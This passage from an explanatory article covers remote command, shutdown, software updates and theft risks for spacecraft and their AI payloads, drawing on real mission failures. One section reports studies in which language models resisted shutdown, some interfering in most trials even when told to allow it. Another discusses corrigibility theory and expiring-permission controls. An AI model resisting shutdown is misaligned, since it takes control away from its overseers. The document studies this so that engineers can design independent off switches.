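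*NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* reported the researchers' view that intruders could have seized control of countless missions, including NASA's Mars rovers. They were describing a hypothetical attack, and the warning came from a company that sells the tool that found the flaw. PrimeTimer's *AI uncovers years long security flaw exposing NASA spacecraft to potential hijacking* adds that an attacker would first have needed an operator's login details, and that several human reviews of the code had missed the flaw.

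More flaws in CryptoLib became public in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-21900 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21898*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, each describe a mistake in how the library read memory. Version 1.4.3 fixed both. CERT.hr rates the second 8.2 for severity, with a high impact on availability and none on integrity, so the main danger was that the software would stop working, not that it would accept a forged command. This is still serious for a craft out of reach, because operators can't stop a machine if the program that checks their commands has crashed.

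An intruder can also get in before the cryptographic unit adds the tag. In August 2026, researchers disclosed that AIT-GUI, a browser-based console for NASA's ground control software, accepted commands without checking who was using it. Fadelli's *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands* (2026) explains that the danger depended partly on how each team had set up the console. Outsiders could get in through a console exposed on the network or, according to SC Media's *NASA ground control software vulnerability could allow spacecraft access* (2026), by tricking an operator. SC Media also reported advice to install version 2.5.2, check the console's network settings and review past commands.

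The first fix appears to have been incomplete. According to *Control console without access protection*, an independent review found that version 2.5.2 blocked some routes to the console but still did not properly check users. CYSAT reports that NASA shelved the console after a second fix. It also reported on November 2 that the ground software for F Prime, another NASA system, still had no login.

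If a console like this feeds a cryptographic unit that tags whatever it receives, an intruder's command will reach the craft with a valid tag. NASA addresses this weakness by advising missions to protect the process that generates commands as well as the link.

### Genuine but wrong

A valid tag proves that whoever made it had the key, but not that the command was wise. Voyager 2's own operators sent the commands that turned its antenna away from Earth, and Mars Global Surveyor's own operators sent the software load with two wrong addresses, so the commands and the load would both have passed any cryptographic check.

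An authentication tag does not show that an order was lawful or who gave it. An employee acting without permission can produce the same tag as the mission director if both have access to the key. The protocol is not designed to provide non-repudiation, which is proof to a third party of who sent a message. A shared key could not provide it, because either end could have made the tag. Operators who may later need to show who wrote and approved a command have to keep that record on the ground.

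A cryptographic tag does not show whether anyone reviewed a command written by an AI. When Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, engineers tested and edited the commands before sending them. If a control center connected its planning software directly to its cryptographic unit, an unreviewed draft would get the same kind of tag as a reviewed one, and the spacecraft could not distinguish them.

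## Switching the machine off

Operators use "off" for at least four different actions, so what happens after a craft accepts a genuine command to switch off depends on which one they mean.

| Action | What stops | What can keep running | How operators reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one program | The AI agent or planner | The computer it ran on and all other programs | Start the program again |
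| Cut power to the AI computer | Everything on that computer | The spacecraft bus, with its radio and fault protection | Restore the power |
| Silence the radio | Transmissions | All the computers, and the receiver | Command the transmitter back on |
| Retire the craft | Eventually everything | Nothing that operators can use | Usually impossible |

If an agent on a healthy satellite is photographing the wrong coastline, stopping the program is enough. But that relies on the computer's own software, so operators also need a way to cut the power if the computer doesn't respond. They silence the radio mainly to avoid interfering with other people's signals. To retire a satellite, they typically move it out of the way, use up or vent its fuel and disconnect its batteries so that nothing can explode later. They turn off the radio last, because they can't correct a mistake afterwards.

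Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already passed to other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between AI agents from different organizations can lead to failures that no single organization's controls can reach. The satellite's operators could switch off their own agent, but they would have to ask other companies to stop theirs.

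### Built to restart

Nobody can press the power button on a spacecraft that switches off by mistake, so engineers give it ways to turn itself back on. A watchdog timer restarts a computer that stops responding, and a solar-powered rover can start up again when the morning sun reaches its panels.

These features can undo a deliberate shutdown. If operators stop an AI program that a watchdog timer is monitoring, the watchdog restarts the computer, which loads the program again. Operators might also cut power to the AI computer, only for a fault to restart the whole satellite a week later. If the startup list includes the AI computer, it comes back on without anyone deciding to turn it on.

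When the AI is only a payload, designers can avoid both problems with a simple power controller on the bus, separate from the AI computer. A shutdown could then go like this:

1. The bus receives an authenticated command to switch off the AI computer.
2. The power controller tells the computer to save its work.
3. It waits for a fixed time, such as one minute.
4. It cuts the power, whether or not the computer has replied.
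5. It records the "off" setting in memory that survives a power failure, and keeps the power off until it receives a command from the ground.
6. The bus reports the current flowing to the AI computer, which should now be zero.

The AI computer should have no way to operate the switch or change the stored setting. The PLATO station in Antarctica shut down its instruments in the same order, first sending a command and then cutting the power.

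An AI is harder to shut down when it runs on the main computer, which also points the craft and operates its radio. Cutting that computer's power could lead to the loss of the craft, so a simpler program or a spare computer has to take over first, usually by putting the craft into safe mode.

### Spirit would not sleep

In January 2004, NASA's Mars rover Spirit became unable to switch itself off. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson, two engineers who worked on the problem, trace it to how the rover handled files in its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

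Each time the computer started, it built an index of those files in its working memory. The index kept space for files the rover had already deleted, so it grew throughout the mission. On January 21, the rover's 18th Martian day, the index ran out of room, and a program that was trying to create a file froze. A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, as designed. Each restart rebuilt the same oversized index and a program froze again, so within a day the rover was stuck in a loop.

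Engineers had designed the Spirit rover to wait before restarting when its software failed during startup, so that people had time to send commands. It waited 15 minutes the first two times and an hour the third, then repeated the pattern. The rover also switched between stored copies of its software, but this did not help because every copy read the same flash memory. The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"* reported more than 125 restarts.

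Spirit was supposed to turn off its computer every afternoon to save power. The shutdown routine first had to close the file system, but the frozen program had locked it. The routine had no time limit, so it waited indefinitely for the lock and the computer stayed on.

On the third day of the problem, the team noticed that the rover was warmer and its battery lower than they had predicted, which suggested that it had been on all night. They sent a shutdown command, and the radio signal stopped at the expected moment. Fifty minutes later, they checked by commanding the rover to send a short signal. It replied, which it could not have done if it had been off. The shutdown command had ended the transmission but left the computer running.

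That night, the software detected that the battery was low and tried to shut the rover down, but failed for the same reason. A separate circuit, built to stop the batteries from draining completely, then disconnected them, which cut power to the computer. The rover's clock, which was wired directly to the batteries, kept running.

Cutting the power did not fix the problem, because the computer would load the same files when it restarted. From 8:30 the next morning, Mars time, the team repeatedly sent a command for the software to start without the flash memory. The rover's hardware processed this command and set a marker for the software to read at startup, so the command could work even while the software was failing. The team then ordered a restart, and the rover started properly. Later that day, they ordered it to shut down for 24 hours. They twice commanded it to send a signal, and this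 time got no reply.

The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to set it again each morning until they cleared the flash memory. Spirit returned to normal science on its 33rd Martian day.

A similar problem could affect an AI agent that stores its plans or notes. If a bad plan is in permanent memory, restarting the agent will bring the plan back. Operators need a way to start the computer without loading that memory, and this method should not depend on the agent's own software.

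### Galaxy 15 would not stop transmitting

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat television satellite, stopped responding to its operators on April 5, 2010, but kept transmitting. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* reports that an Intelsat vice president later attributed the failure to an apparent problem with the firmware (built-in software) in the telemetry and command equipment.

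The satellite, in geostationary orbit, began to drift past others that used the same frequencies. About a month after the failure, Intelsat tried to shut down the payload that relayed television signals. *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* reported that the attempt did not work.

Intelsat then had to wait for the satellite to lose power. The spinning wheels that kept it pointed at the Earth were approaching their limit. Once they reached it, the satellite would turn away, its solar panels would lose the Sun and its battery would drain. According to *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010), engineers first expected this in August, but the satellite held its position until mid-December. By then it had passed more than a dozen working satellites. Engineers had devised new ways to avoid interference, and the operators of those satellites reported no significant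 disruption.

TV Technology's *Galaxy 15 Successfully Rebooted* reports that by mid-December the battery had run down far enough to shut off 95 percent of the electrical payload. On December 23, 262 days after the failure, the battery drained completely. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* explains that this reset the command unit, as designed. The satellite's panels drifted back into sunlight, and it began to accept commands again. Operators put it into safe mode and switched off the television payload.

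Losing power helped operators regain control of both Spirit and Galaxy 15, but Galaxy 15 took much longer to lose it. Spirit's batteries ran down within days because the rover could not sleep at night. Galaxy 15's panels could power its transmitter for as long as they faced the Sun. A timer that did not depend on the faulty firmware and cut power to the payload after a week without commands might have stopped the transmissions in April.

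In its guidance for small satellites, the International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) advises builders to make a transmitter's remote shutoff work independently of all other systems.

### What the radio rules require

Satellites have to be able to stop transmitting because a faulty transmitter can drown out other signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, sets out Rule 22.1 of the international Radio Regulations in *Space services*. The rule requires satellites to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" (a command sent from a distance) whenever the regulations call for it. ITU warned its members in a circular that the builders of some satellites might not be including such devices.

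The American rule allows more choice of method. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC, requires satellites and ground stations to have devices that ensure a "definite cessation of emissions". It gives battery life, timing devices and ground commands as examples. The FCC adopted the order in July 2026, but this requirement will not take effect until the agency announces a date. The rule it replaces, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has almost the same wording but covers only satellites. A stricter rule for amateur satellites, *Space station* in the eCFR, requires them to be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the FCC orders it.

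Galaxy 15 shows the difference between the two approaches. Its battery did bring the transmissions to a definite end, but only after 262 days. The international rule can't guarantee an immediate stop either, because it requires satellites to carry a device, and the device can break.

These rules apply to radio signals, not to computing. A satellite could turn off its transmitter and keep an AI model running for as long as it had power. It could also keep exchanging data by laser, because the Radio Regulations define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz, and laser light has a much higher frequency.

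Operators therefore need other evidence that a computer has stopped. Spirit's team used temperature, battery charge and a request for a signal. For an AI computer in a payload, the simplest evidence is the current that the bus measures on the computer's supply line. A powerful processor also gives off a lot of heat, so its temperature should fall after a shutdown. Operators lose these readings when they turn off the transmitter, so they should first confirm that the computer is off.

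### Carry on, or stop when permission runs out

Designers also have to decide what an AI should do if contact ends. Most spacecraft keep running, and a command-loss timer prompts them to try to restore contact. The alternative is to give the AI permission to operate for a limited time, so that it stops unless someone renews the permission.

For decades, computer scientists have used permissions that expire. In *Leases* (1989), Gray and Cheriton proposed giving a computer the right to use a shared file for a fixed period. If the computer crashed or the network failed, the right still ran out, and other computers could then safely change the file without contacting the first one.

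Similar ideas appear in proposals for controlling AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, favors AI services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources over a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. Petrie (2024) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip stops working unless it has a current license from a regulator. The license is a signed message that the chip can check without a constant connection. Petrie proposed this mainly to enforce export controls on chips, but operators could apply the same method to a computer on a satellite.

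On a spacecraft, the power controller would store the AI computer's permission to run and its expiry time. Operators would send a new, authenticated permission before the old one expired. If none arrived, the controller would shut down the AI computer, while the spacecraft bus kept the craft operating and able to receive commands. Neither routine commands nor an automatic program on the ground should renew the permission, because a person should decide on each renewal.

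A permission shorter than a solar conjunction would interrupt some of a healthy Mars orbiter's work, as a command-loss timer that short would. With a longer permission, the AI could keep running after operators had lost the ability to stop it. If the orbiter's receiver failed just after a 21-day permission was renewed, the AI could continue for three weeks. Operators could instead let the permission lapse during conjunction, much as Perseverance's operators set aside its planner in 2023.

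Operators can set a much shorter permission period for an AI in low orbit. If the satellite normally has contact every few hours, a one-day permission allows for several missed contacts and still limits an unsupervised run to a day.

Either default can also go badly wrong. An AI that carries on may repeat a mistake for months. An AI that stops may abandon useful work because an antenna on the ground broke, and anyone who jams the uplink for long enough can make it stop. Stopping can also destroy the machine if the AI is steering it. For example, an undersea vehicle would probably never come back if its controller shut down under an ice shelf.

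For an AI payload, expiring permission is usually the better choice, because a lapse mainly means lost work and the spacecraft bus can wait for new commands. An AI that steers needs a simpler controller ready to take over when its permission ends. In the undersea case, that controller would have to be able to bring the vehicle home without further instructions.

### Whether an AI would accept shutdown

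An ordinary software error kept Spirit from shutting down, but researchers have also studied whether an AI that pursues goals might have a reason to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or switch it off. An AI usually can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it may have an incentive to prevent shutdown. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may instead try to get itself switched off. The paper examines several ways to balance these incentives, none of which fully solves the problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) suggests making the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to them. Acting at once has an expected value of zero. If the AI waits for people who know which it is,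 they allow the good action and switch the AI off before the bad one, for an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The AI therefore does better by letting them control the switch. Delay weakens this argument. If waiting for a reply from Earth lowers the expected value by 6, deferring to people is worth −1, and the AI no longer has an incentive to wait.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave 13 existing models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered with it. They ran more than 100,000 trials with varied instructions.

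Some models interfered with shutdown much more often than others, in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. The wording and position of the instruction also affected how often models interfered. In an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one.

Researchers disagree about what causes this behavior. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued that the models in the earlier test had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they told the models that shutdown took priority, the models complied every time. This suggests that unclear instructions explain much of the earlier result. They explain less of the later one, in which some models interfered despite being explicitly told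 not to.

All the models in these tests are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests also used a short, artificial task, so the percentages don't predict how often an AI on a satellite would resist shutdown. But the tests do show that operators can't assume a model will shut down because someone told it to. The models in the tests could affect the shutdown mechanism. A model can't affect a separate power controller, so operators who use one can shut the model down without its cooperation.

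### Can people switch off AI in orbit?

In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma argues that AI systems in orbit "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected" and describes them as immune to states' "kill-switches". Sharma was responding to SpaceX's plan for a constellation of up to a million data center satellites, which the FCC has since authorized, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*.

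The claim is mostly wrong for the company that runs the satellites. An orbital data center has to exchange data with users on Earth, so it will probably be in contact more often than most spacecraft. A command reaches low orbit in a fraction of a second, and a satellite can relay it to others that are out of range of the ground. If a satellite has a separate power controller, the operators can switch off its AI computer and keep the rest running. They can also disconnect the AI from users at the ground stations, although the computer would stay on.

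A government with authority over the company can order it to do these things. The company's staff, offices and many of its ground stations are on Earth. New FCC rules will require operators to identify the ground stations that control their satellites. Operators can give the call signs of stations in the United States and the city and country of stations abroad, or they can provide a 24-hour contact at their control center and a list of stations they may use. They must also secure satellite commands against unauthorized use. American officials would know whom to contact, and the company would have a protected way to carry out their order.

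Sharma's argument is stronger for governments without that authority. A country can close ground stations on its own territory and block local users, but it can't make a foreign company turn off its satellites. No government can easily cut the power to a satellite, as police can at a data center by entering the building. If the company refuses to cooperate, officials could try to take over its control center, but they would need its keys and people who know how to operate the satellites.

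Some of these difficulties exist on Earth too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI law and concludes that regulators' intermittent oversight does not equip them to intervene effectively in what AI agents do, an argument that does not depend on where the computers are.

The claim is also partly right about satellites that break down. Intelsat could not switch off Galaxy 15's payload for more than eight months. Such failures are rare, but if one satellite in 10,000 stopped responding to commands, a fleet of a million would include 100 that its operators could not switch off. Air resistance would eventually bring down a dead satellite in low orbit, but from 550 kilometers this usually takes years. Expiring permission would stop the AI on most of those 100 satellites within a day or so, unless the fault had also damaged the power controller.

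## Changing software and models from afar

Operators can stop a mistake by switching a program off, but they usually have to send new software to correct it. A bad update can leave a craft unable to receive the next one, so engineers keep a way to restore the old version.

### An update from start to finish

Suppose engineers find an error in the flight software of a Mars orbiter. A careful update goes like this:

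1. Engineers write the change, colleagues review it, and the person responsible for the spacecraft approves it.
2. The team tests it on a ground twin, a copy of the onboard computer with simulated sensors and motors. If it fails, they go back to step 1.
3. Ground software splits the file into numbered pieces and sends them.
4. The craft reports which pieces are missing, and the ground sends those again.
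5. The craft calculates a fingerprint of the complete file and compares it with the one the operators sent. It also checks that the file came from a key holder, as it does for a command.
6. It stores the new version beside the old one.
7. On a command from Earth, it starts the new version on trial and begins a countdown.
8. If the telemetry looks right, operators send a command to confirm the new version. If the countdown ends first, the craft restarts with the old one.

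Resending missing pieces of a file is slow over a long link. A 10-megabyte file splits into 10,000 pieces of 1,000 bytes. If noise destroys 1 percent of the pieces sent, about 100 are missing after the first round and one after the second. Each extra round takes up to 44 minutes at Mars and two days at Voyager 1.

The countdown has to allow for the delay too. If signals take 22 minutes each way and operators need an hour to study the telemetry, a confirmation takes at least 104 minutes to arrive, so a one-hour countdown would undo even good updates. The confirmation should come from people, because new software with a bad goal could easily report that it was working well. If an update breaks the radio, the confirmation never arrives and the old version returns automatically.

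A ground twin is useful only if it does the same work as the craft. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes preparing a small satellite to train an AI model on a graphics processor. The team first tested the power supply by having the processor multiply matrices continuously, which used more power on average than training would. But when they ran the training program on an engineering model, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds. Training drew brief spikes of current that the earlier test had not produced. The team fixed this by running the processor in a 15-watt mode instead of a 20-watt one.

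### The fallback image

A software image is a complete stored copy of the software that an onboard computer can start from. The flight computer on Lupu and colleagues' satellite has a read-only "golden image", which it loads after every power reset. Operators put updates in a second image. If that one fails, the computer returns to the golden image at the next start. The separate AI computer has a snapshot of its files from launch, and a microcontroller outside that computer can trigger a restore from the snapshot.

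If nobody can overwrite the fallback image, no mistaken or forged update can destroy it. However, any flaw in it stays for the life of the craft. If someone discovers a security hole in it years after launch, the craft would still go back to that vulnerable version in an emergency. A long mission could instead carry three images. One would be permanent and very simple, able only to keep the craft safe and receive new software. Operators could replace the other two, but only one at a time.

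Replacing a fallback image should require separate approval from that given for ordinary updates. Neither the running software nor an AI agent should be able to write to that image, since either could copy its own error into it.

The fallback also has to work without data that an update may have damaged. Spirit's spare copies of its software did not meet this requirement, because they all read the same flash memory. For an AI model, the fallback has to include the old weights and settings as well as the old program.

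### How long an upload takes

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the uplink rate. Voyager 1 receives commands at 16 bits per second (Matsumoto, 2016, *Voyager Interstellar Mission*). The other two rates below are assumptions, one for a probe closer to Earth and one for a satellite in low orbit.

| Update | Voyager 1, 16 bits/s | Deep-space probe, 2,000 bits/s | Low orbit, 1 million bits/s |
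|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, 512 bytes | 4.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Vision model, 10 MB | 58 days | 11 hours | 80 seconds |
| Language model, 4 GB | 63 years | 185 days | 8.9 hours |

These figures count only hours of contact and assume that no data is lost and the link carries nothing else. With 12 hours of contact a week, the probe would need almost a whole week's contact to receive the vision model and just over seven years to receive the language model. A low-orbit satellite with 40 minutes of contact a day could receive the language model in about two weeks.

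Whenever they can, operators therefore send only the part that changes. For a language model, that might be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the original ones. A 20-megabyte adapter would take 22 hours to send at 2,000 bits per second. Lupu and colleagues reduced the upload further by sending only labels for pictures the satellite had already taken and letting it do the training. The labels came to 172 kilobytes, while the weights would have been 6.5 megabytes, about 38 times as much.

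A partial update works only if the craft has exactly the version the operators think it has. The craft should therefore check the old version's fingerprint before applying the change and the finished version's fingerprint afterwards.

### Voyager 1's repair

In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data, although it still accepted commands. On March 1, 2024, the team sent a command meant to prompt the computer that packages data to send back the contents of its memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* calls this command a "poke". The reply arrived two days later.

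One memory chip in a Voyager 1 computer had failed. The chip stored only 256 bits, but each belonged to a different word of memory, and a program can't use a word with a bad bit. The computer lost about 3 percent of its memory, including some of its software. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* reports that the computer's backup memory had failed in 1981.

No free space in Voyager 1's memory was large enough for all the affected code. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) explains that engineers divided the code into sections, stored them in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They began with the code for engineering data and sent it on April 18. A signal took 22.5 hours each way, and on April 20 the team read the probe's condition for the first time in five months. They then moved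 the code for science data. In June, SpaceNews reported that two of the four working instruments had resumed on May 19 and that the other two had needed further work.

The team could not test this update before sending it. Their test copy of the spacecraft did not survive a move in the early 1990s, and Matsumoto wrote in 2016 that the data computer had no simulator, so the team made only very simple changes there and made the rest in a different computer. This time they had to change the data computer itself, and a JPL engineer told EEJournal that they had checked the code "by inspection only". Sending untested code would be a poor way to update a healthy craft, but the risk was reasonable here because the probe was already sending nothing useful and could still receive a correction.

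### Phobos 1, Viking 1 and Hitomi

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 toward Mars in July 1988. On August 29, controllers sent a software upload with a single wrong character. The Space Review reports that the upload switched off the system that controlled which way the craft pointed, and that the onboard operating system had no safeguard to prevent this. The craft turned its solar panels away from the Sun and its batteries ran down. Controllers learned of the problem when the craft missed a planned contact on September 2, according to the Brazilian university UFRGS. Engineers could have programmed the craft to require a second, different command before turning off such a vital system.

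By 1982, after six years on Mars, the Viking 1 lander's batteries were wearing out, and a group of experts recommended a new way of charging them. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, records that operators sent the new sequence on November 19. It mistakenly overwrote the directions for pointing the main antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the lander lost both its uplink and downlink.

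Ground staff normally checked that the bits loaded for transmission matched the planned commands, but this could not reveal that the commands would overwrite something important. Comparing the new sequence's addresses with a map of the lander's memory would have shown the overlap. Mars Global Surveyor's operators made a similar mistake in 2006.

Engineers used an old simulation program to work out where Viking Lander 1's antenna would point if the lander read battery settings as angles, and found that it would face Earth only by chance, on certain days. They sent commands for four months, sometimes 30 every 20 minutes, but heard nothing. The lander also had a program, installed that January, that would make it transmit after about two months without commands. This guarded against a broken receiver but relied on the same antenna. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*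 (1983) announced a last attempt to listen for that signal in May, but nobody has heard from the lander since.

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke up less than six weeks after its launch in February 2016. It had extended a long boom, which changed the distribution of its mass, so operators had to adjust how its thrusters fired. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, Japan's space agency, describes how one program calculated the new settings and a person typed them into another. The second program needed the negative numbers entered as positive ones. The operator, who was doing this job for the first time, did not know that, and the programs had no manual.

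A simulator was available. One employee of the company that supported the mission asked a colleague aloud to run it, but did not make clear that the new thruster settings needed checking. Nobody checked them, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had. Operators sent the settings on February 28.

They did no harm for 27 days because Hitomi normally steered with spinning wheels. On March 26, its software wrongly concluded that the satellite was rotating and used the wheels to stop it, which set it turning. When the wheels approached their limit, Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. JAXA's simulations indicate that the wrong settings made the thrusters speed up the spin until the solar panels and the boom broke off. The satellite had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

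Checks for completeness and origin would not have caught any of these errors, since all three uploads were genuine. A trial period might have saved Phobos 1 and Viking 1, if each craft had gone back to its old software and data in time. It probably would not have saved Hitomi, because the settings mattered only in safe mode and a day-long trial would have looked normal. When an update changes something that runs only in an emergency, engineers have to simulate the emergency. Triggering a real one in flight is risky. STEREO's operators lost a spacecraft during a planned test of its reset.

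### Models replaced and retrained in orbit

Operators can train a new AI model on Earth and send its weights to the satellite, or have the satellite do some of the training. *Intelligent Spectrum Management in Satellite Communications* (2025) also describes a mixed approach, in which engineers train a model on the ground and the satellite adjusts it with local data. Most examples so far are experiments on small satellites.

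The European Space Agency (ESA) launched OPS-SAT in 2019 as a laboratory for new software. Lupu and colleagues quote a claim that the satellite carried out the "first re-training of an onboard AI model with live in-flight data". *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes an ESA competition to develop models that could run on OPS-SAT. Lupu and colleagues also list Φ-sat-2, launched in August 2024, as using machine learning to process data in orbit, but they don't say that it trained any models.

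In *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023), Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues trained only a tiny part of a model aboard D-Orbit's ION SCV004 satellite. A fixed network reduced each small image to 128 numbers, and the satellite then trained a classifier with 129 adjustable numbers to decide whether the image showed clouds. One pass through the 1,305 training images took less than a tenth of a second. The classifier found about 95 percent of the cloudy images, and about 97 percent of the images it labeled cloudy were cloudy. The experiment showed that training in orbit is fast, but because the images came from a different satellite, Sentinel-2, it did not show that a satellite can adapt to its own camera.

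*Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a plan to train AI aboard SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite, without sending its pictures to Earth. The satellite would report when and where it took each picture. Software on the ground would use other satellites' observations to estimate whether the scene was cloudy, then send the estimate up as a training label.

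Lupu and colleagues went further by using a model trained in orbit to steer a satellite. The satellite had a heat-sensing camera and a network that picked out the Moon in its images. On August 8, 2025, the satellite trained the network on 40 labeled images in about 13 minutes. The network then guided attempts to keep the camera pointed at the Moon. In the first attempt the code crashed, and in several others the satellite kept swinging past its target. One cause was a setting that people had entered wrongly, which doubled every correction. If the Moon was 10 pixels to the left, the satellite turned as if it were 20 pixels away. After the team corrected this and other settings, the average error over three minutes fell from 177 pixels on January 10, 2026, to 7.4 pixels on January 26.

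Starcloud, an American company that wants to build orbital data centers, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025. Starcloud says that in December the satellite became the first spacecraft to train a large language model, nanoGPT. Lupu and colleagues call the model small, and training it is much less demanding than retraining a multi-gigabyte model. But a satellite that can train a language model could one day update its own model without waiting for an upload.

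### Why a small change can spread

When engineers change one line of ordinary software, they can usually trace which functions use it. In a neural network, one weight may affect the answer to almost every input. Consider a toy cloud detector that labels a picture cloudy if its score is above 1:

score = a × brightness + coldness

In the approved version, a = 1. The detector misses low, warm clouds over the sea, so engineers retrain it on pictures of them, which raises a to 1.2.

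| Picture | Brightness | Coldness | Approved version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud over the sea | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90, clear (wrong) | 1.06, cloudy (right) |
| Bright desert | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90, clear (right) | 1.08, cloudy (wrong) |

The retraining fixed the model's errors on clouds but made it worse on deserts, even though it used no desert images. The reason is easy to see when a model has only one adjustable number, but Lupu and colleagues' network has about 1.6 million, assuming each takes four bytes.

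Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the old version gets 500 of 10,000 test pictures wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. If they share only 150 of those errors, the new version gets 250 pictures wrong that the old one got right. Engineers should compare the two versions picture by picture and pay most attention to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. They can also run the new model in shadow mode before it takes over.

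A model that learns on board drifts away from the version that people tested and approved, and operators may not have a copy of the changed model. A model of 129 numbers is easy to send down, but one of 6.5 megabytes would take more than seven hours at 2,000 bits per second. A fingerprint of the weights would show that they had changed, but not how the model's behavior had changed.

It is also difficult to predict on Earth how training a model in orbit will turn out. *PAseos Simulates the Environment for Operating multiple Spacecraft* (2023) reports simulations in which satellites trained a model together. The model's accuracy depended partly on when the satellites had contact and when they passed through the Earth's shadow.

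A craft can store a fixed set of test pictures and run the model on them after every training session. For 1,000 pictures, a record of whether each answer was right or wrong takes up 125 bytes, which the craft can send to Earth in half a second. If the score falls too far, the craft can restore the approved weights without waiting for Earth. The test catches only the kinds of failure that the pictures cover.

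### Learning on board or staying fixed

Růžička and colleagues argue that where the link is poor, training on board may be better than sending new weights, and possibly more secure. Lupu and colleagues would ideally like spacecraft to adapt without any supervision from the ground. Both want craft to cope with places that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory. Keeping a model fixed does not make it safe, because one trained on pictures of the Moon may do badly at an icy moon of Jupiter, and its test results would be little help in predicting how it performs there.

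Keeping a version fixed lets people know what they are running. Perseverance's planner took control only after months of testing. If it had rewritten its own rules every night, it would soon have been a different program from the one tested. Engineers can also investigate a fixed model's mistake by running the same version on Earth.

Much of the dispute is about who supplies the labels, the right answers a model learns from. Růžička and colleagues say training on board is feasible when the craft has reliable labels, for example from a calibration target, a familiar location or a better-equipped satellite. At an unexplored moon, it may have only the calibration target. Adaptation is therefore often hardest to do well where it would help most. Methods that need no labels would avoid the shortage but give people even less say in what the model learned.

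Lupu and colleagues' practice was more cautious than their long-term aim. People chose the images and labels, the satellite trained the model in three sessions on two days, and the team used the model between those days without changing its weights. This approach is sensible for a model that sorts pictures or points a camera. People should have a stronger reason to change a model that steers a craft through a landing or controls its power, and they should have a proven controller ready to replace it. Jeremy Frank's 2020 prediction that spacecraft would not learn in flight has proved wrong for small experiments, but not yet for that kind of control.

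Operators can also switch learning off before a long break in contact, such as solar conjunction. The craft may then perform a little worse for two weeks, but when contact returns it will still be running the version of the model they last tested.

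## Theft or escape of the model

Operators can switch off or update only the copies of a model that they control. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on another computer, where the owner's limits have no effect. No guard checks the model's actions, its permission to run never expires, and a shutdown command sent to the original doesn't reach the copy.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of making the model. In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Stolen weights are easy to use, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that, unlike an idea or an algorithm, they are too large for anyone to memorize and harder to move secretly.

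### Exposure in orbit, at sea and on the ice

Hardly anyone can physically access a satellite in orbit, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it radio signals. A thief on Earth can also reach the ground stations, control software and suppliers that the satellite depends on.

An undersea vehicle that aborts a mission in open water usually floats to the surface and waits for a ship. Another ship may reach it before its owner's does and take it. A vehicle under an ice shelf is much safer from thieves, but its owners may never recover it.

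An unattended polar station stays in a known place and has no guards for most of the year. It is hard to reach, since expeditions visit Dome A in Antarctica for only about three weeks each summer. Attackers could still target a station's satellite link and suppliers all year.

### The glider China seized in 2016

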